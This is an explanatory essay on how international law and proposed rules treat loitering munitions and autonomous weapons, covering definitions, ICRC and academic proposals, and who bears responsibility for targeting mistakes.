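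The hardest case is a munition that continues toward a truck a person has marked. If it can only track that truck, the person selected the target and the software steers. But if it can lose the truck and then attack a similar one, it can select a target, though its maker may call this finding the same target again.

The same weapon can therefore fall into different categories under the American and UN definitions. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on which targets the weapon is intended to attack, while the UN definition depends on what it is capable of attacking. A capability test is harder to evade through careful wording in marketing material. But it also covers more weapons, possibly including some ordinary anti-radiation missiles, and outsiders may not be able to apply it without seeing the software.

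### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that armies may use some autonomous weapons, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning those that target people. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC's main reason is that such weapons would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

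The working paper would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as military radars, tanks, missiles and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. The distinction is especially useful for loitering munitions because hours may pass between the decision to launch and the strike, and in that time the bus may stop being a military object while a tank will not. The rule would have left a target like the bus in Nagorno-Karabakh to a person's judgment, though that person could still have been wrong.

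The ICRC's rules would allow the Harpy in principle, because an air-defence radar is a military object by nature. But a seeker could mistake a weather radar for an air-defence radar, and restricting targets to objects that are military by nature doesn't protect a family living next to a correctly identified one. The ICRC therefore also supports the UN draft's ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. After the November conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

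### Bode and Watts's recommendations

Bode and Watts recommend stricter rules, including a binding agreement that preserves real-time, direct human assessment of specific targeting decisions. The agreement would also limit how long, how widely and in what surroundings weapons such as loitering munitions can operate with automated targeting, and would ban target profiles that represent people. Bode and Watts would prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, and they want states to publish more about the quality of human control, including operators' training.

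Requiring a person to assess each target would rule out the way armies normally use the original Harpy. It would also settle several questions that Article 57 and the Pentagon's directive leave open. But it would also prevent armies from using an autonomous weapon even where they had good reason to believe that everything in the area was an enemy vehicle.

The ban on machine learning seems too broad. It would cover software that chooses targets by itself, but apparently also software that only draws a box around a truck for an operator to examine, or follows a truck that the operator has marked. Software like this can mislead operators if its suggestions are poor, but it can also help them notice an ambulance. A rule about what the software may decide would separate these uses better than a rule about how developers built it. Publishing error rates and training standards would be useful with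 or without a treaty.

### The case for relying on existing law

Russia told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It said that states should choose their own forms of human control and that weapons with AI could reduce harm in war. At the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group, also named India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations.

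This position has some merit. Article 57 already prohibits a reckless search of a busy road, whether by a pilot or a program, and a state that ignores it might also ignore a new treaty. New rules could also become outdated quickly, or ban a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the artillery it replaced.

Existing law leaves the most important choices about loitering munitions to the attacker's judgment of what is feasible. Article 57 sets no fixed limit on how long a weapon may search or what it may do after losing its link. It is also hard for outsiders to enforce, since they would have to know what the commander expected. A rule against autonomous weapons that target people, or a time limit on searches, would be easier to apply. Austria similarly warned at the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. New rules would mainly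 add clarity, because the most harmful attacks are already illegal.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

The UN draft of December 2025 includes the principle that states and people can't transfer responsibility to machines. This rules out blaming the weapon but doesn't settle which person is responsible.

A soldier who intentionally attacks civilians commits a war crime, and some courts have extended this to reckless attacks. An honest mistake usually isn't a war crime, though an army can discipline a soldier for carelessness or for breaking its rules of engagement. Commanders are responsible for their own decisions and may be criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their troops. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation. Developers may face lawsuits, but American courts often protect military contractors that built what the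 government specified and warned it of dangers they knew about.

Suppose an operator mistakenly approves an attack on a farmer's truck that software has labelled as an army truck. If children were visibly climbing out of it, the operator bears most of the blame. If the picture was a blurred infrared image and the battery was nearly flat, more of the blame belongs to a commander who sent the munition to the edge of its range and told crews to trust the label. The developer shares responsibility if it knew that the software often confused the two kinds of truck but didn't warn the army.

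Even when a person approves an attack, punishment may not follow. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

Responsibility for a missed abort depends largely on timing. By the earlier estimate, a Switchblade operator needs about 5.3 seconds to see a civilian, decide and abort the strike. If a cyclist appears three seconds before impact, the operator can't prevent the strike and shouldn't be blamed for failing to. An operator who watches the cyclist for 15 seconds and does nothing may have broken the duty to cancel. If the operator was looking at another munition's video at the time, the commander who assigned both munitions to one person is more at fault. The developer would be responsible if the abort command failed, or if it told operators in the manual that they could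 abort two seconds before impact when the weapon needed four.

Responsibility for **a tracking error after link loss** is harder to assign. Suppose an operator marks an army truck, the link fails, and the tracker switches to a civilian truck passing close by. The operator chose a lawful target and could not correct the error, so responsibility moves to earlier decisions. A commander who allowed the munition to continue without a link on a road full of civilian trucks took an obvious risk. A developer that knew the tracker often confused passing vehicles should have fixed it or warned the army, and the state should have tested for this in its weapons review. If the road was normally empty and the fault had never appeared in thorough tests, nobody may have been at fault.

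**When a seeker chooses the wrong radar**, there is no operator to blame for the choice. Suppose a Harpy attacks an airport's weather radar. If planners knew about the airport and still used a broad frequency range, they are directly responsible, because they approved a search that included its radar. If an intelligence officer gave them the wrong frequencies, the error began with that officer. If the target profile was narrow and correct but the seeker measured the signal wrongly, responsibility depends on whether the developer and the state tested the seeker properly. An attack on a mobile weather radar that nobody could have known about might be no one's fault.

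| Case | Operator | Commander or planner | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken approval | Ignored clear signs that the target was civilian | Left too little time for a check | Hid a known recognition fault | Gave poor training or poor rules |
| Missed abort | Saw the danger in time and did nothing | Gave one person too much to watch | Supplied an abort command that didn't work as promised | Never tested the abort realistically |
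| Tracking error after link loss | Marked the target carelessly | Allowed attacks without a link near civilian traffic | Hid a known tracking fault | Approved the mode without adequate tests |
| Wrong radar | No operator | Set too broad a profile or too large an area | Supplied a seeker that measured signals wrongly | Approved the weapon without adequate tests |

### Whether a responsibility gap remains

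The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible. Programmers can't predict everything such a weapon will do, commanders don't control its choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow was writing about machines that learn and make their own decisions.

This argument is weak for current loitering munitions. A Harpy attacks signals that match its profile, and a tracker follows patterns in an image. People can foresee many of the ways these functions fail, even if they can't predict a specific failure. Someone also decides to use the weapon in a particular place, with a set response to a lost link. A person who makes that decision carelessly is not excused by the absence of an operator at the moment of attack.

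A smaller gap in responsibility remains when many people each contribute a little to a mistake but none is careless enough to punish. For example, a developer slightly overstates a tracker's reliability, a reviewer tests it only in good weather, a commander relies on the review, and an operator relies on the commander. Criminal law handles such cases badly because it usually requires one person with a guilty state of mind. Command responsibility doesn't help much either, since it generally depends on a crime by a subordinate, and a munition can't commit a crime.

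The state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. But Article 57 mostly requires effort rather than results. If an army did everything feasible and civilians still died, it may have broken no rule and owe their families nothing. The same is true when an ordinary missile's fin sticks and it hits a house. Autonomous functions could make such deaths more common, because they allow armies to attack in places where a jammer would previously have stopped them. They could also make violations harder to prove, since a munition's records often don't survive the strike.

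The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no one broke the law. This would compensate families without having to find a guilty soldier, and would give armies a financial reason to prefer weapons that make fewer mistakes. Families would still have to show whose weapon caused the harm and, if the rule covered only autonomous weapons, that the weapon was autonomous. A state could pay for every civilian its loitering munitions kill by mistake, which would avoid the argument about how the weapon chose its target.
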